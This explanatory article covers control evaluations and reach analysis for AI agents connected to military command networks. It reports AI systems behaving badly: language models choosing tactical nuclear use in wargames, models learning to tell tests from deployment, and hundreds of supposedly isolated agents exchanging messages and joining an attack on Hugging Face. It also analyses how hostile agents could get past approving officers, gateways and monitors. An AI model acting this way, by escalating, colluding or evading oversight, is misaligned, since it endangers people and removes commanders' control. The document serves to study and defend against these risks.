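# Control evaluations of AI agents in military command networks

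## AI agents in military command networks and how they are tested

A control evaluation tests the safeguards around an AI agent, which is software that pursues an objective by taking its own actions. The testers assume that the agent may be hostile, so they put an attacker in its place, leave the safeguards unchanged, and measure the worst harm the attacker manages to do. AI safety researchers developed the method mostly for software work, such as agents that write code or look after computer systems. Armed forces have begun to connect AI agents to the networks through which commanders direct units, sensors and weapons, and it is not obvious that the method gives sound results there.

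### Command, control and tasking

Command and control (C2) is the way a formally appointed commander directs the forces placed under his or her authority in order to carry out a mission, according to the US Department of Defense definition used in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026). The term also covers the personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures used to do this. Under this definition, command sets the intent and the initial conditions, and control modifies those conditions as the situation changes. For example, a commander exercises command by deciding that a bridge must be taken by dawn, and a staff officer exercises control by bringing a company out of reserve when the first attempt stalls. The definition doesn't specify who or what performs each function, so it still applies to a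 headquarters where software does part of the job.

Tasking means giving a unit, weapon, sensor or subordinate agent something to do, such as ordering an artillery battery to fire or requesting that a drone watch a road. A command network consists of the people, software and links through which a force receives its tasks and reports back. Usually, a commander states an intent, a staff turns it into a plan, an operations centre writes the orders, and subordinate headquarters break each order into smaller jobs for their own units. Someone who never signs an order can therefore have considerable influence over what a force does.

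### What an AI agent consists of

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with other software, and Richard and colleagues describe the usual parts. An orchestrator, which is a control loop, passes the objective to the model and prompts it for the next step. The model interprets the situation and selects an action. Tools carry out the action, for example by querying a database, calling a sensor or making an entry in a connected C2 system. Memory holds the working context and, in some designs, information kept from one session or operator to the next. The orchestrator feeds the result of each step back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

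An orchestrator can also split a job among other agents, called subagents. In one planning example from Richard and colleagues, one subagent models supply needs, another models strike options and a third models intelligence collection. The orchestrator then combines their answers into courses of action for a commander. Agents often pass such answers along in ordinary language instead of a fixed data format, which makes them harder to check automatically.

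An assessment of whether an agent can task forces should start with its tools, because an agent without a connection to an ordering system cannot enter an order, however capable its model. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with such a connection will exercise whatever authority its tools allow, whether or not a commander has explicitly granted it. An agent restricted to giving advice can still influence forces.

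### How a recommendation can shape an order

In one of five illustrative scenarios described by Richard and colleagues, an agent tracks the status, readiness and availability of units across a theatre of operations. It queries reporting systems, logistics feeds and communications networks. When it finds a better use for a unit, it proposes a new assignment to the commander without waiting for a request, but it does not issue orders.

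Suppose the agent proposes two changes an hour before the main force is due to commit itself. The first moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The second reassigns the unit that is screening the main force, which means watching the approaches and giving warning. If the commander accepts the second change, the main force will go forward unscreened when it is most vulnerable. Yet the two proposals look alike on a list of recommended changes, because each gives one unit a new assignment.

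The agent's advice becomes an order through a series of ordinary steps. The agent chooses which sources to query, and so determines which facts about each unit are treated as current. It uses those facts to work out which units are available, then proposes an option to the commander, who is busy with other things and approves it. A staff officer writes the order and the screening unit leaves. Humans made every formal decision, but the agent supplied the content of the order and much of the information that the commander would have used to check it. An agent could do similar damage by leaving out an option, since a commander cannot approve a move that nobody has proposed.

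Memory adds to the difficulty. In a maritime scenario from the same authors, an agent maintains the shared picture of ships and aircraft from one watch to the next. The relieving officer inherits the agent's inferences along with the original observations and cannot tell them apart. In another scenario, an agent reorders priorities at one level of command, which triggers new taskings at the levels below.

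These scenarios are thought experiments. An alert operations officer might well notice that the screen was about to disappear, and Richard and colleagues did not test how often officers would. The scenarios do show that limiting an agent's formal authority to making recommendations does not determine how far its output can travel through a headquarters.

### Agent Network

The clearest public example of such agents entering military command is Agent Network, a programme launched on 25 June 2026 by the US Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The programme is meant to shorten the time between identifying a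 critical development and acting on it. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The contractors include Palantir, whose command-and-control technology also underpins the department's Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a newer company that supplies software for coordinating agents.

Its first uses are for military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to officials cited by MeriTalk. The longer-term plan is to offer agents through one common network so that individual units need not build their own tools. However, a single faulty or compromised component in a common network could affect many headquarters at once.

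When it launched Agent Network, the department said that the system does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. The release includes no test methods, thresholds or information about who will do the testing. This is normal for such an announcement, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether anyone will test the system on the assumption that one of its agents is hostile.

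The programme's stated scope has also gone beyond presenting options. In January the Department of War described Agent Network as supporting battle management and decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The January description is compatible with the June one, since a person can approve every step. But approving every step is more demanding than choosing from a list of options, and the people doing it may be working very fast.

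Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports doubts raised at the launch by an unnamed intelligence security official in the department who has no direct part in the programme. The official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but conceded that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. This is one person's view, and it concerns agents across the department, not a known defect in Agent Network.

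Little seems to have become public about Agent Network itself since June. More recent news concerns Maven, which fuses data and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put its user base at about 50,000 people in January and more than 100,000 by late September. The growth came during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Neither official was speaking about Agent Network, and the strike figure does not show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, but it gives an idea of how quickly people would have to make judgments if agents began to supply more of the options.

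### Testing how an agent behaves

Army Cyber Command is deciding whether to trust a separate group of agents by watching them work. It began developing these agents in April 2026 for the Army's part of the department's information network. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, explained that people currently check all of the agents' work. The command monitors their performance, retrains them where necessary and lets them do more alone as they show what they can do. This is a sensible way to detect incompetence, because an agent that makes mistakes will probably make some of them while people are checking its work.

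Researchers apply the same logic in a more controlled form when they place language models in invented situations and record their choices. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed powers. Each pair played six games and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one to represent accidents.

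The main result was that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games: Claude in 86 percent, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, so a tester who ran only open-ended games would have badly underestimated the risk. Payne similarly concludes that safety tests need to vary the time pressure as well as the scenario and the opponent.

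*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found much lower rates of nuclear use than Payne did. It used single multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios and put each question to eight models five times. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, although threats were much more common. Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games with at least one nuclear use, and his games averaged about 16 turns. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use on every turn, it would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. Payne observed a far higher rate, so the models' role and the course of the games presumably made a difference too. Jensen and colleagues also found that a model gave the same answer in all five runs for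 only 43 percent of the crisis questions.

Both studies show how certain models tend to respond under certain conditions. Neither placed a model inside a headquarters with permissions, monitoring and a staff, so neither measured how much of a bad recommendation would have got past those checks. A more serious limitation is that both assume the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science backed by more than 30 countries, found that models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from real deployment, according to a summary by Fattahi (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a model can tell that it is being tested, good conduct in the test is weaker evidence of good conduct afterwards. More trials of the same kind would not solve this, because they would have the same flaw.

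### Testing the safeguards against a hostile agent

A control evaluation avoids the problem because it does not require knowing the agent's goals. It treats the agent as untrusted, meaning that nobody has established that it will behave well. The agent might be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society (International AI Safety Report, quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals). Someone might have tampered with it, or it might be working as designed on inputs that an enemy has manipulated. In each case, the person responsible for the safeguards needs to know how much harm the agent could do from its position in the network.

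A control evaluation of the force-allocation agent could take place in a simulated headquarters. The defenders set up safeguards, which limit the agent's actions from outside it. These could include permissions on its tools, software that monitors its output, an officer who must approve each proposal, and a means of revoking its access. The testers agree beforehand on a measure of harm, such as the number of units that leave their posts against the commander's plan. The red team, the testers who play the attacker, then replaces the agent's behaviour with an attack policy, a harmful way of behaving designed for the test. The attacker has the same information, tools and permissions that the agent would have. The safeguards, including the people who form part of them, operate as they would in service. At the end, the testers record the worst harm that the safeguards failed to prevent.

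Evaluators normally also record how much useful work the safeguards still allow. A headquarters could get a perfect safety score by blocking every proposal from the agent, but it would then have no reason to use it. If too much harm gets through, the defenders change the safeguards and the red team tries again.

Let H(b) be the harm that results when the agent follows behaviour b with the safeguards in place. A behavioural test tries to estimate H for the agent's own behaviour by sampling situations and observing what the agent does. A control evaluation looks for the largest value of H(b) over all the behaviours open to something in the agent's position. The agent's own behaviour is one of these, so its harm cannot exceed that maximum. Evaluators therefore don't need to know whether the agent is loyal, confused or waiting for a chance to do harm.

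A red team finds only the best attack it can come up with in the time available, so its result is a lower bound on the worst case. If it manages to displace three units out of forty, the defenders still can't rule out an attack that displaces four. To argue from the result that the arrangement is safe, they also need a reason to think that a real hostile agent would not do much better than the red team. The argument gets weaker as agents become more capable than the people and software that imitate them. It also depends on the test setting resembling the real one, because a safeguard that works in a simulated headquarters may fail in a real one where the staff are tired.

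A military buyer would therefore want both kinds of test. A behavioural test can show that an agent is likely to give escalatory advice, which a control evaluation would not show. If the agent has a spotless record, a control evaluation can still show that its safeguards would not stop it if that record proved misleading.

### From software work to the tasking of forces

Published control evaluations mostly test agents on software work, such as programming or system administration. The harm takes place inside a computer system, so the testers can reset everything and run the trial again. In a command network, the worry is that an untrusted agent could set military units in motion, and a unit that has driven in the wrong direction cannot be reset. The agent could do this through software permissions and through people who read its recommendations, believe them and pass them on.

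"Command reach" here means the set of units and systems that one node in a command network could cause someone to task, directly or through others. This is a working label, not an established military term. Authorised reach is the part that the node has formally received. Effective reach is what the node could bring about given how well the safeguards work in practice, which may be less well than on paper.

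The force-allocation agent's authorised reach and effective reach can differ widely. It has no authorised reach, because it may only make proposals. Its effective reach includes the screening unit if the commander tends to accept its proposals, and may include many other units if several headquarters rely on the same picture. Evaluators can calculate part of this reach from a map of permissions and links. The rest depends on how well monitors and approving officers perform against an agent that is trying to get past them, which control evaluations are designed to measure. It is uncertain whether they can do so for a military force, partly because Richard and colleagues' review of 240 documented testing practices found that agents weaken the assumptions testers rely on when applying results to systems in the field.

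## Calculating which units an agent could task

A directed graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges), can map an agent's permissions and links. The nodes are people, software agents, headquarters and units. An arrow means that the first node can task the second, or can cause the second to task someone else. For example, an agent that can write to a battalion's order queue has an arrow straight to the battalion. An agent that only makes recommendations has an arrow to the officer who reads them, and the officer has arrows to the units he or she commands.

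Authorised reach counts only the units that the agent's formal permissions cover. To find the maximum reach, an evaluator ignores the safeguards and counts every unit that can be reached by following arrows from the agent. A computer can do this quickly even for a large network because it needs to follow each arrow only once.

Effective reach takes more work to calculate because it depends on how often the safeguards fail. The evaluator gives each arrow the probability that a harmful tasking gets through at that point. To simulate one attack, a computer keeps each arrow with that probability, removes the rest and counts the units that the agent can still reach. The average over many simulated attacks is the expected effective reach. *Fast and Scalable Influence Estimation in the Independent Cascade Model* (Požar and Krész, 2026) describes the same procedure for a model of how information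 or disease spreads through a network. In that model, the expected number of nodes reached is the sum of every node's probability of being reached.

Calculating which units an agent could task does not require predicting what the agent will choose to do. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove in *SoK* that no general procedure can decide in advance whether an arbitrary agent will keep within a fixed set of permissions for every possible input. Their proof uses an agent that takes a forbidden action only if some other program eventually stops running, and no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. The proof does not support their conclusion that fixed permissions cannot govern such agents, because a gateway can refuse every order outside an agent's permissions without predicting the orders. The proof is better read as a reason to calculate reach on the assumption that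 the agent will try anything open to it, as a control evaluation does.

### Twelve battalions and one officer

In a hypothetical force of 12 battalions, an agent may task 4 directly, and nothing checks those orders. For the other 8, it sends recommendations to an officer, who passes a harmful one with probability 0.2. The agent's authorised reach is 4 and its maximum reach is 12. Its expected effective reach is 4 + 8 × 0.2 = 5.6. If the officer is tired and passes harmful recommendations with probability 0.6, the expected effective reach rises to 4 + 8 × 0.6 = 8.8, even though the agent's permissions are the same.

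These averages can mislead. If the officer judges each of the 8 recommendations separately, the total will usually be around 5 or 6 battalions, close to the average of 5.6. But if the agent presents all 8 as one plan, which the officer accepts or rejects as a whole, the total will be either 4 or 12.

| Officer's pass rate | How the officer decides | Expected reach | Chance of 8 or more battalions | Chance of all 12 |
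|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Separately for each | 5.6 | 6% | About 1 in 390,000 |
| 0.2 | Once for all eight | 5.6 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6 | Separately for each | 8.8 | 83% | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | Once for all eight | 8.8 | 60% | 60% |

The difference between the first two rows would matter a great deal to a commander who could cope with losing seven battalions but not eight. Each of the eight battalions has a probability of 0.2 in both rows, and only the connection between the decisions differs. The probability for each node therefore would not distinguish the two rows, although Požar and Krész recommend using it instead of an expected total, which they warn can hide which nodes are at risk.

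If the officer decides separately whether to task each of the eight battalions, the evaluator draws eight arrows that open or close independently. If the officer makes a single decision for all eight, the evaluator draws one uncertain arrow from the agent to the officer, then eight certain arrows from the officer to the battalions. The evaluator can't tell which drawing is right from the organisation chart alone, because it depends on how the staff present and approve plans.

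A second officer would help if he or she judged independently. Two officers who each pass 20 percent of harmful recommendations would together pass 4 percent, and the expected reach would fall from 5.6 to 4.3. If the second officer simply trusts the first, the expected reach does not change. The standard model allows one attempt per arrow, but an agent in a headquarters can usually try again, which increases its expected reach. With three attempts at each battalion, each judged afresh, the chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.49 and the expected reach from 5.6 to 7.9.

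Effective reach can also be smaller than authorised reach. If a monitor stopped three quarters of harmful direct orders, the agent would reach an average of 1 of its own 4 battalions directly and 1.6 through the officer, or 2.6 in total.

The figure of 0.2 has to describe the officer's performance against an attacker. An officer may catch nearly all of an honest agent's mistakes and still pass a recommendation that a red team has written to look routine. The probabilities on the graph therefore depend on the attack policy, and an evaluator who takes them from ordinary operations will probably underestimate a hostile agent's reach.

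### Why evaluators usually have to simulate

The battalion example needs one line of arithmetic because only one route leads to each battalion. In any strict chain of command, the evaluator could likewise multiply the probabilities along the single path to each unit. Real headquarters have cross-links. A false report might influence a battalion's orders through the operations officer, through a logistics cell that reads the same report, or through a neighbouring headquarters that copies from both. Simple multiplication gives the wrong answer here because these routes share some links and so tend to succeed or fail together. The direct method is to go through every combination of open and closed links, but 40 uncertain links have about 1.1 trillion combinations.

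Engineers know this as a network reliability problem. They usually calculate the probability that two points in a power or telephone network will stay connected when links fail at random, and they want it to be high. A defender of a command network would calculate the same probability for an agent and a battalion, but want it to be low. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that the problem is #P-complete (Feng, Fu and Guo, *Approximating two-terminal network reliability*, 2026). Roughly, this means that it is as hard as counting all the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and that a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. The problem stays hard even on networks without loops.

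*Scheduling a Cascade with Opposing Influences* (2013) includes a proof that computing just the expected number of reachable nodes is also #P-complete. However, *Linear-Time Exact Computation of Influence Spread on Bounded-Pathwidth Graphs* (2026) gives a fast exact method for networks that can be laid out in a long strip, with only a few nodes at any point connecting one side to the other. A single brigade's network might have that shape, but a theatre's probably would not if every headquarters reads the same operational picture.

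*Principled Network Reliability Approximation* (2018) reports that researchers and practitioners rely on simulation for large networks with no special structure. With M independent runs, the standard error of the estimated probability for any one node is at most 1/(2√M), so 10,000 runs bring it to 0.005 or less. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

In the battalion example, 10,000 runs would estimate the expected reach with a standard error below 0.04 battalions. But the expected reach differs by 3.2 battalions depending on whether the officer passes 20 or 60 percent of harmful recommendations, which is unknown. For ordinary purposes, then, the quality of the input probabilities matters much more than the mathematical difficulty.

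Simulation can miss rare events. If an agent had a one-in-a-million chance of causing someone to task a missile unit, a simulation with 10,000 runs would have a 99 percent chance of never showing this, and the evaluator would record a zero. Laumanns and Zenklusen (2007), in *Estimation of Small s-t Reliabilities in Acyclic Networks*, developed a sampling method for small probabilities on networks without loops and tried it on networks of up to a million nodes. Feng and colleagues now have a method that works on any network. It estimates the probability of a connection to within a chosen percentage of the true value, however small that value is, and its computing time grows only moderately with the size of the network.

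They also show that a comparable method is unlikely to exist for the probability that there is no connection. This limitation is acceptable for a defender, because the small probability that matters is normally the chance that an attack gets through.

### How delegation can limit reach

Another way to study reach is to trace how permissions change as one agent hands work to another. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) considers a person who gives a task to an orchestrator, which passes part of it to a subagent, which may do the same again. Software outside the agents records the scope of each holder of authority, called a principal: the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle and the combinations of actions it may not carry out. When a principal delegates, the recipient gets only the permissions that appear in both the delegator's scope and the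 recipient's own role, while prohibitions accumulate with each delegation.

In addition, each resource r has a harm score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. Each principal has a ceiling on the total harm score it may use up, β_max, and the software keeps track of how much it has consumed. Muruaga then defines the maximal blast radius of the principal at position i as

BR_max(p_i) = R(S(p_i)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p_i) − β_consumed(p_i)}

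Here R(S(p_i)) is the set of resources within the principal's scope. The second set contains the resources whose scores fit within the principal's remaining budget. A resource has to be in both sets to be taskable.

The main theorem is that BR_max(p_i) ⊆ BR_max(p_(i−1)), which means that a principal's blast radius never contains anything outside the blast radius of whoever delegated to it. Scope cannot widen at any delegation, so the first set cannot gain members. The ceiling cannot rise, and each recipient inherits its delegator's consumption, so the remaining budget cannot rise and admit new resources.

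Suppose a planning agent may task 12 battalions and has used 0.2 of its ceiling of 1.0. It delegates to a logistics agent whose role covers three supply battalions, with a score of 0.3 each, and an artillery battalion with a score of 0.7. Muruaga's default setting cuts the ceiling to 70 percent at each step, so the logistics agent has 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 left. Its blast radius includes the supply battalions but not the artillery battalion, even though its role covers both.

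The definition is cautious in that it counts units the agent could task individually but not together. All three supply battalions count because each fits the budget by itself, but tasking one would leave a budget of only 0.2, too little to task either of the others.

This result is useful for designing agent networks because an attacker who takes over a subagent deep in the chain can do no more damage than that position allows, whatever the model does. But the theorem depends on several conditions, most of which would be hard to meet in a command network.

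### Testing the conditions against a command network

The theorem requires cumulative budgets, because a subagent that started with a fresh budget might be able to use resources that its delegator's own budget no longer allowed. In a command network, someone would have to keep these budgets up to date across headquarters that may lose contact with each other for hours. Muruaga's design refuses any action whose authority it cannot verify, which is a sensible default in an office. A commander under attack may prefer an agent that keeps working when the link goes down, but the guarantee no longer holds once staff override the refusal.

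The theorem also covers only one chain at a time. If the planning agent delegates to two subagents and each has 0.5 left, they could together spend 1.0, although the planning agent had only 0.8. To prevent this, the software would have to deduct both subagents' spending from a shared budget as they act. Budgets and records of past actions also apply only to a single session, while a military operation may last for weeks. Muruaga acknowledges that the guarantee does not cover attacks spread over several sessions.

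Muruaga also assumes that the attacker cannot compromise the software that checks permissions, the approval service or the log. Every security design must assume that some components are secure, and a small gateway is easier to protect than a language model. But an enemy state would have a strong motive to attack the gateway, and if it succeeded, it would gain everything the gateway protects.

A bigger problem for the theorem than any of these is that people act on agents' recommendations. In Muruaga's chain, authority passes down from a person to the agents, but agents in a headquarters send recommendations up to people with wider authority. In the battalion example, the agent's scope contains 4 battalions and the officer's contains 12. If the officer accepts a harmful recommendation, the resulting order carries the officer's wider authority. The agent has then caused someone to task battalions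 outside its blast radius, even though every condition of the theorem still holds.

So the theorem limits only an agent's authorised reach, and its effective reach can exceed that whenever it can persuade somebody. Muruaga's design requires human approval for high-impact actions, but a hostile agent would try to persuade the approver, and the paper's experiments only simulated approval.

### Influence between agents

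Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, models influence between agents as a graph whose nodes are the agents. An arrow can run from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, because an agent that receives a task can influence the sender through its reply. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach along the arrows.

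To measure how widely a set of actions spreads, Parisel uses the organisation chart. The distance between two actions on different resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

where D is the depth in the chart of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both resources, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Every additional level that separates two actions from a common parent makes the distance four times larger, before any change in F. An agent's direct radius is the greatest distance between any two actions that it holds itself. Its effective radius is the greatest distance between any two actions in its effective autonomy.

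In Parisel's worked example, one agent has permission for two actions in a company's finance division and has a direct radius of 0.055. It writes to a queue read by another agent, which can use a signing key in engineering. The smallest part of the company that contains both finance and engineering is one level higher, so the first agent's effective radius is 0.219, four times its direct radius, even though nobody gave it new permissions. The military equivalent would be an agent that works within one brigade but supplies data to an agent in another.

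Muruaga proves that reach cannot grow along a chain of delegation, while Parisel shows that it can grow along a chain of influence. The results are compatible because delegation and influence are different relations. A command network has both, and an evaluator who traced only delegation would miss the officer in the battalion example.

Parisel's "effective" radius is closer to maximum reach than to effective reach, because it does not measure how likely influence is to succeed. If the officer counted as a node, the agent's effective autonomy would cover all 12 battalions whether the officer passed 1 percent of harmful recommendations or 99 percent. Parisel presents the radius as a cautious screening test and does not claim that every path gives an agent real power of command.

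The calculation can underestimate an agent's reach, though, because the graph leaves out arrows whose potential influence falls below a threshold set by the organisation. In the worked example, this removes a real return channel between two agents, which scores 0.014. An evaluator who wanted an upper limit would set the threshold to zero. The radius also measures organisational distance, not the number of units, so an agent that could task 12 battalions in one brigade might have a smaller radius than one that could task two battalions in different divisions.

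### Several compromised agents at once

Parisel also defines three conditions under which a group of agents could collude. In the first, one agent can approve another's access and also influence what it does. In the second, an agent can manipulate the agent that approves its requests. In the third, influence links two parts of an organisation that are supposed to stay separate. In a headquarters, the second condition would apply to a targeting agent that requests strikes and also supplies the evidence a clearance agent relies on.

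Two pairs of agents in Parisel's example meet one of these conditions, although each of the four has an effective radius of 0.219, well within the individual limit of 0.5. An inspector who checked only each agent's radius would have approved all four. The framework identifies such pairs but gives no bound on how much a group could do together.

Groups of agents matter because armed forces are likely to buy many copies of one model, which could share a flaw. Suppose three brigades each have an agent that can task 4 battalions, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of turning out to be hostile. If those chances are independent, the chance of losing control of all 12 battalions is one in a million. If a shared flaw would make all three agents hostile together, the chance is 1 percent, or 10,000 times higher. The expected number of battalions under hostile control is 0.12 in both cases.

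Muruaga's baseline is an attacker who controls one principal. As the paper notes, the theorem still holds if the attacker controls several, but only for each chain separately. The blast radius could therefore shrink at every step in all three brigades while the force as a whole lost 12 battalions. Parisel's conditions would not necessarily catch this either, since they require a path of influence between the agents, and copies with the same flaw could act together without communicating.

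Agents may also communicate when nobody expects it. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that joint action by hundreds of agents is a realistic case to include in the calculation. It is not a guide to how agents would behave in a headquarters, because it involved software agents in a software environment.

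In the simple graph model, the expected reach of several compromised agents cannot exceed the sum of their individual reaches, because units that more than one agent can reach are counted only once. Under a two-person rule, the combined reach can exceed that sum. If 8 battalions will move only when one agent requests it and a second agent confirms it, neither agent can reach any of them alone, but together they can reach all 8. An ordinary arrow cannot represent this rule, because whether it passes an order does not depend on another agent's agreement. The evaluator has to add a node that passes an order only when both inputs arrive, then calculate the reach of the pair as well as of each agent.

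Where there are no such rules, a defender can search for the most dangerous group without trying every combination. The defender starts with the agent that has the greatest reach, then keeps adding whichever agent most increases the group's expected reach. Požar and Krész cite a proof that this finds a group with at least 63 percent of the greatest possible expected reach. For example, if the method finds three agents with an expected reach of 6 battalions, no other three can exceed 9.5. The guarantee requires exact figures, but simulation provides only estimates, so in practice the limit is approximate.

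### Faults that spread through shared data

Revoking an agent's access removes its arrows from the graph, but other agents still have what they have already read. Zhan and colleagues studied this in a smart-home service where a planning agent supplied a schedule for several devices. An assistant agent read a wrong entry in the schedule, and its memory carried the error into later tasks, although no agent had exceeded its permissions. When an alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began work, 15 of the service's 81 tasks already depended on the bad data and 7 wrong commands had gone to a lamp. Without intervention, another 13 would follow, the first 7.6 seconds later.

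Zhan and colleagues also compared responses to such faults in a set of workflows with seven agents at three sites. Stopping only the faulty agent prevented further harm in 12 of 42 runs. Stopping every agent prevented it in all 42 but lost all the healthy work at risk. Their system, Airlock, records which agent has read which data. After an alert, it traces the bad data forward and blocks only the work that depends on it. This also prevented further harm in all 42 runs. The default version kept a median of 83 percent of the healthy work at risk, and a more selective version kept 100 percent.

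A graph of a command network needs separate arrows for shared data. If one agent wrongly reports that a bridge is intact, planning agents in three brigades may use that report in their orders within minutes. Shutting down the first agent would not stop any of the three plans. The first agent's effective reach therefore depends on how long the error goes unnoticed. A static graph of permissions does not include this delay, and neither does Muruaga's blast radius or Parisel's.

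It is much less clear that Airlock's success would carry over. The system assumes that every message and command passes through its software. If an officer reads a false report and then briefs a colleague over the radio, there is no record to trace. The system also assumes that the alert correctly identifies the source and that the faults do not adapt to avoid the controls, whereas a control evaluation assumes an attacker that does adapt.

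Even in the laboratory, the prototype's central recorder became overloaded beyond roughly ten agents on three computers. In a stress test with 63 agents, records arrived up to 91 seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided further harm after the alert. A larger recording system might solve this, but a theatre command would have far more than 63 nodes, some on poor links.

### Missing links and the harm of each tasking

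All these calculations start from an inventory of links. A missing link can only make an agent's calculated reach too low, because adding a link never reduces reach. If the agent in the battalion example also feeds a planning tool in a neighbouring force through an unrecorded link, its true maximum reach might be 24 instead of 12. A graph of OpenAI's July tests as designed would have had no links between the agents.

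An evaluator can at least find out which omissions from the inventory would matter most. A network of 100 nodes has 9,900 possible arrows, and a computer can add each missing one in turn and recalculate the maximum reach. If adding an arrow between a logistics database and a fires cell would triple an agent's reach, somebody should check whether that link exists. This helps the evaluator decide where to look, but it cannot prove that the inventory is complete.

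The graph also counts every tasking equally. Ordering a battalion to refuel an hour early adds one to the agent's reach, and so does ordering it into a minefield. The obvious correction is to weight each unit by the harm at stake and add up the weights instead of counting the units. Muruaga's harm scores do something similar for computer resources. By default, 40 percent of a score reflects how many people or systems the resource affects, 40 percent how hard the damage is to undo, and 20 percent how sensitive the data is. A calendar entry scores 0.14 and a company's main database 0.88.

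Fixed scores suit databases better than military units, because a unit's importance can change quickly. A unit that screens the main force may be easy to spare on most days but indispensable for one hour. The harm also depends on what the unit is ordered to do, and Parisel concedes that the distance measure does not distinguish between reading a file and destroying it. Parisel's labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not yet physical safety.

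Another weakness of weights is that several taskings together may do much more harm than the total from each alone. If an agent moves only the screen, the commander can send the reserve to cover the gap, and if it moves only the reserve, the screen can still give warning. If it moves both, the main force is exposed and the commander has nothing to send. Weights on individual units cannot represent this combined harm, so evaluators have to measure it by playing out the attack in a simulated headquarters and seeing what happens to the force.

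## Sandbox tests that replace the agent with an attacker

To calculate an agent's effective reach, an evaluator needs to know how often a harmful tasking gets past each safeguard. The evaluator can estimate this by putting an attacker in the agent's place in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where harmful actions have no outside effect, and counting how often the harm occurs. The result is the probability of harm once something in the agent's position tries to cause it, and does not include the probability that the agent would try.

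### Inserting a known harmful action

Muruaga, who proved a limit on how far authority can spread along a chain of delegation, also tested the design in a sandbox. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every action before it goes ahead. Two of the checks mattered most in this test. One forbids certain combinations of actions within a session, such as reading confidential files and then sending a message outside the organisation. The other compares each action with a task description that the user supplies before the session starts.

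The test used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office jobs in which an agent handles email and calendars, makes bank payments, books travel or works in the messaging program Slack. AgentDojo normally measures whether an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads, so the result depends heavily on how well the model resists. To remove this dependence, Muruaga let the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, begin each job as usual and had the test software insert the attacker's harmful action after the model's first legitimate one. Every agent was in effect fully compromised, and only the gateway could stop the harmful action.

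Muruaga ran each of 609 combinations of a job and an attack twice, once with the gateway and once without. Without the gateway, data theft succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the type of office job. With it, data theft never succeeded. The case numbers below follow from the published percentages.

| Type of harm | Combinations | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
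|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, account takeover and information gathering | 392 | 75–100%, depending on the job and attack | 0% |
| Destruction, such as deleting files | 101 | 38.6% (39 cases) | 4.0% (4 cases) |
| Manipulation, such as false calendar entries | 116 | 90.5% (105 cases) | 12.1% (14 cases) |

Some attacks failed even without the gateway because the inserted action could not work at that point, for instance when the agent had not yet obtained the data it needed. All the destructive attacks in Slack failed for reasons like this. The gateway reduced the number of successful attacks by similar proportions, 90 percent for destruction and 87 percent for manipulation, but these failures make it look much better against destruction than against manipulation.

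Of the paper's 3,154 test instances, only these 609 put a harmful action into a running agent. Another 1,454 checked the gateway's rules against fixed lists of attacks from two other public benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, without running a model. A further 949 measured how much legitimate work the agents could still do, 99 tested chains of delegation, and 43 were variants of attacks that Muruaga designed.

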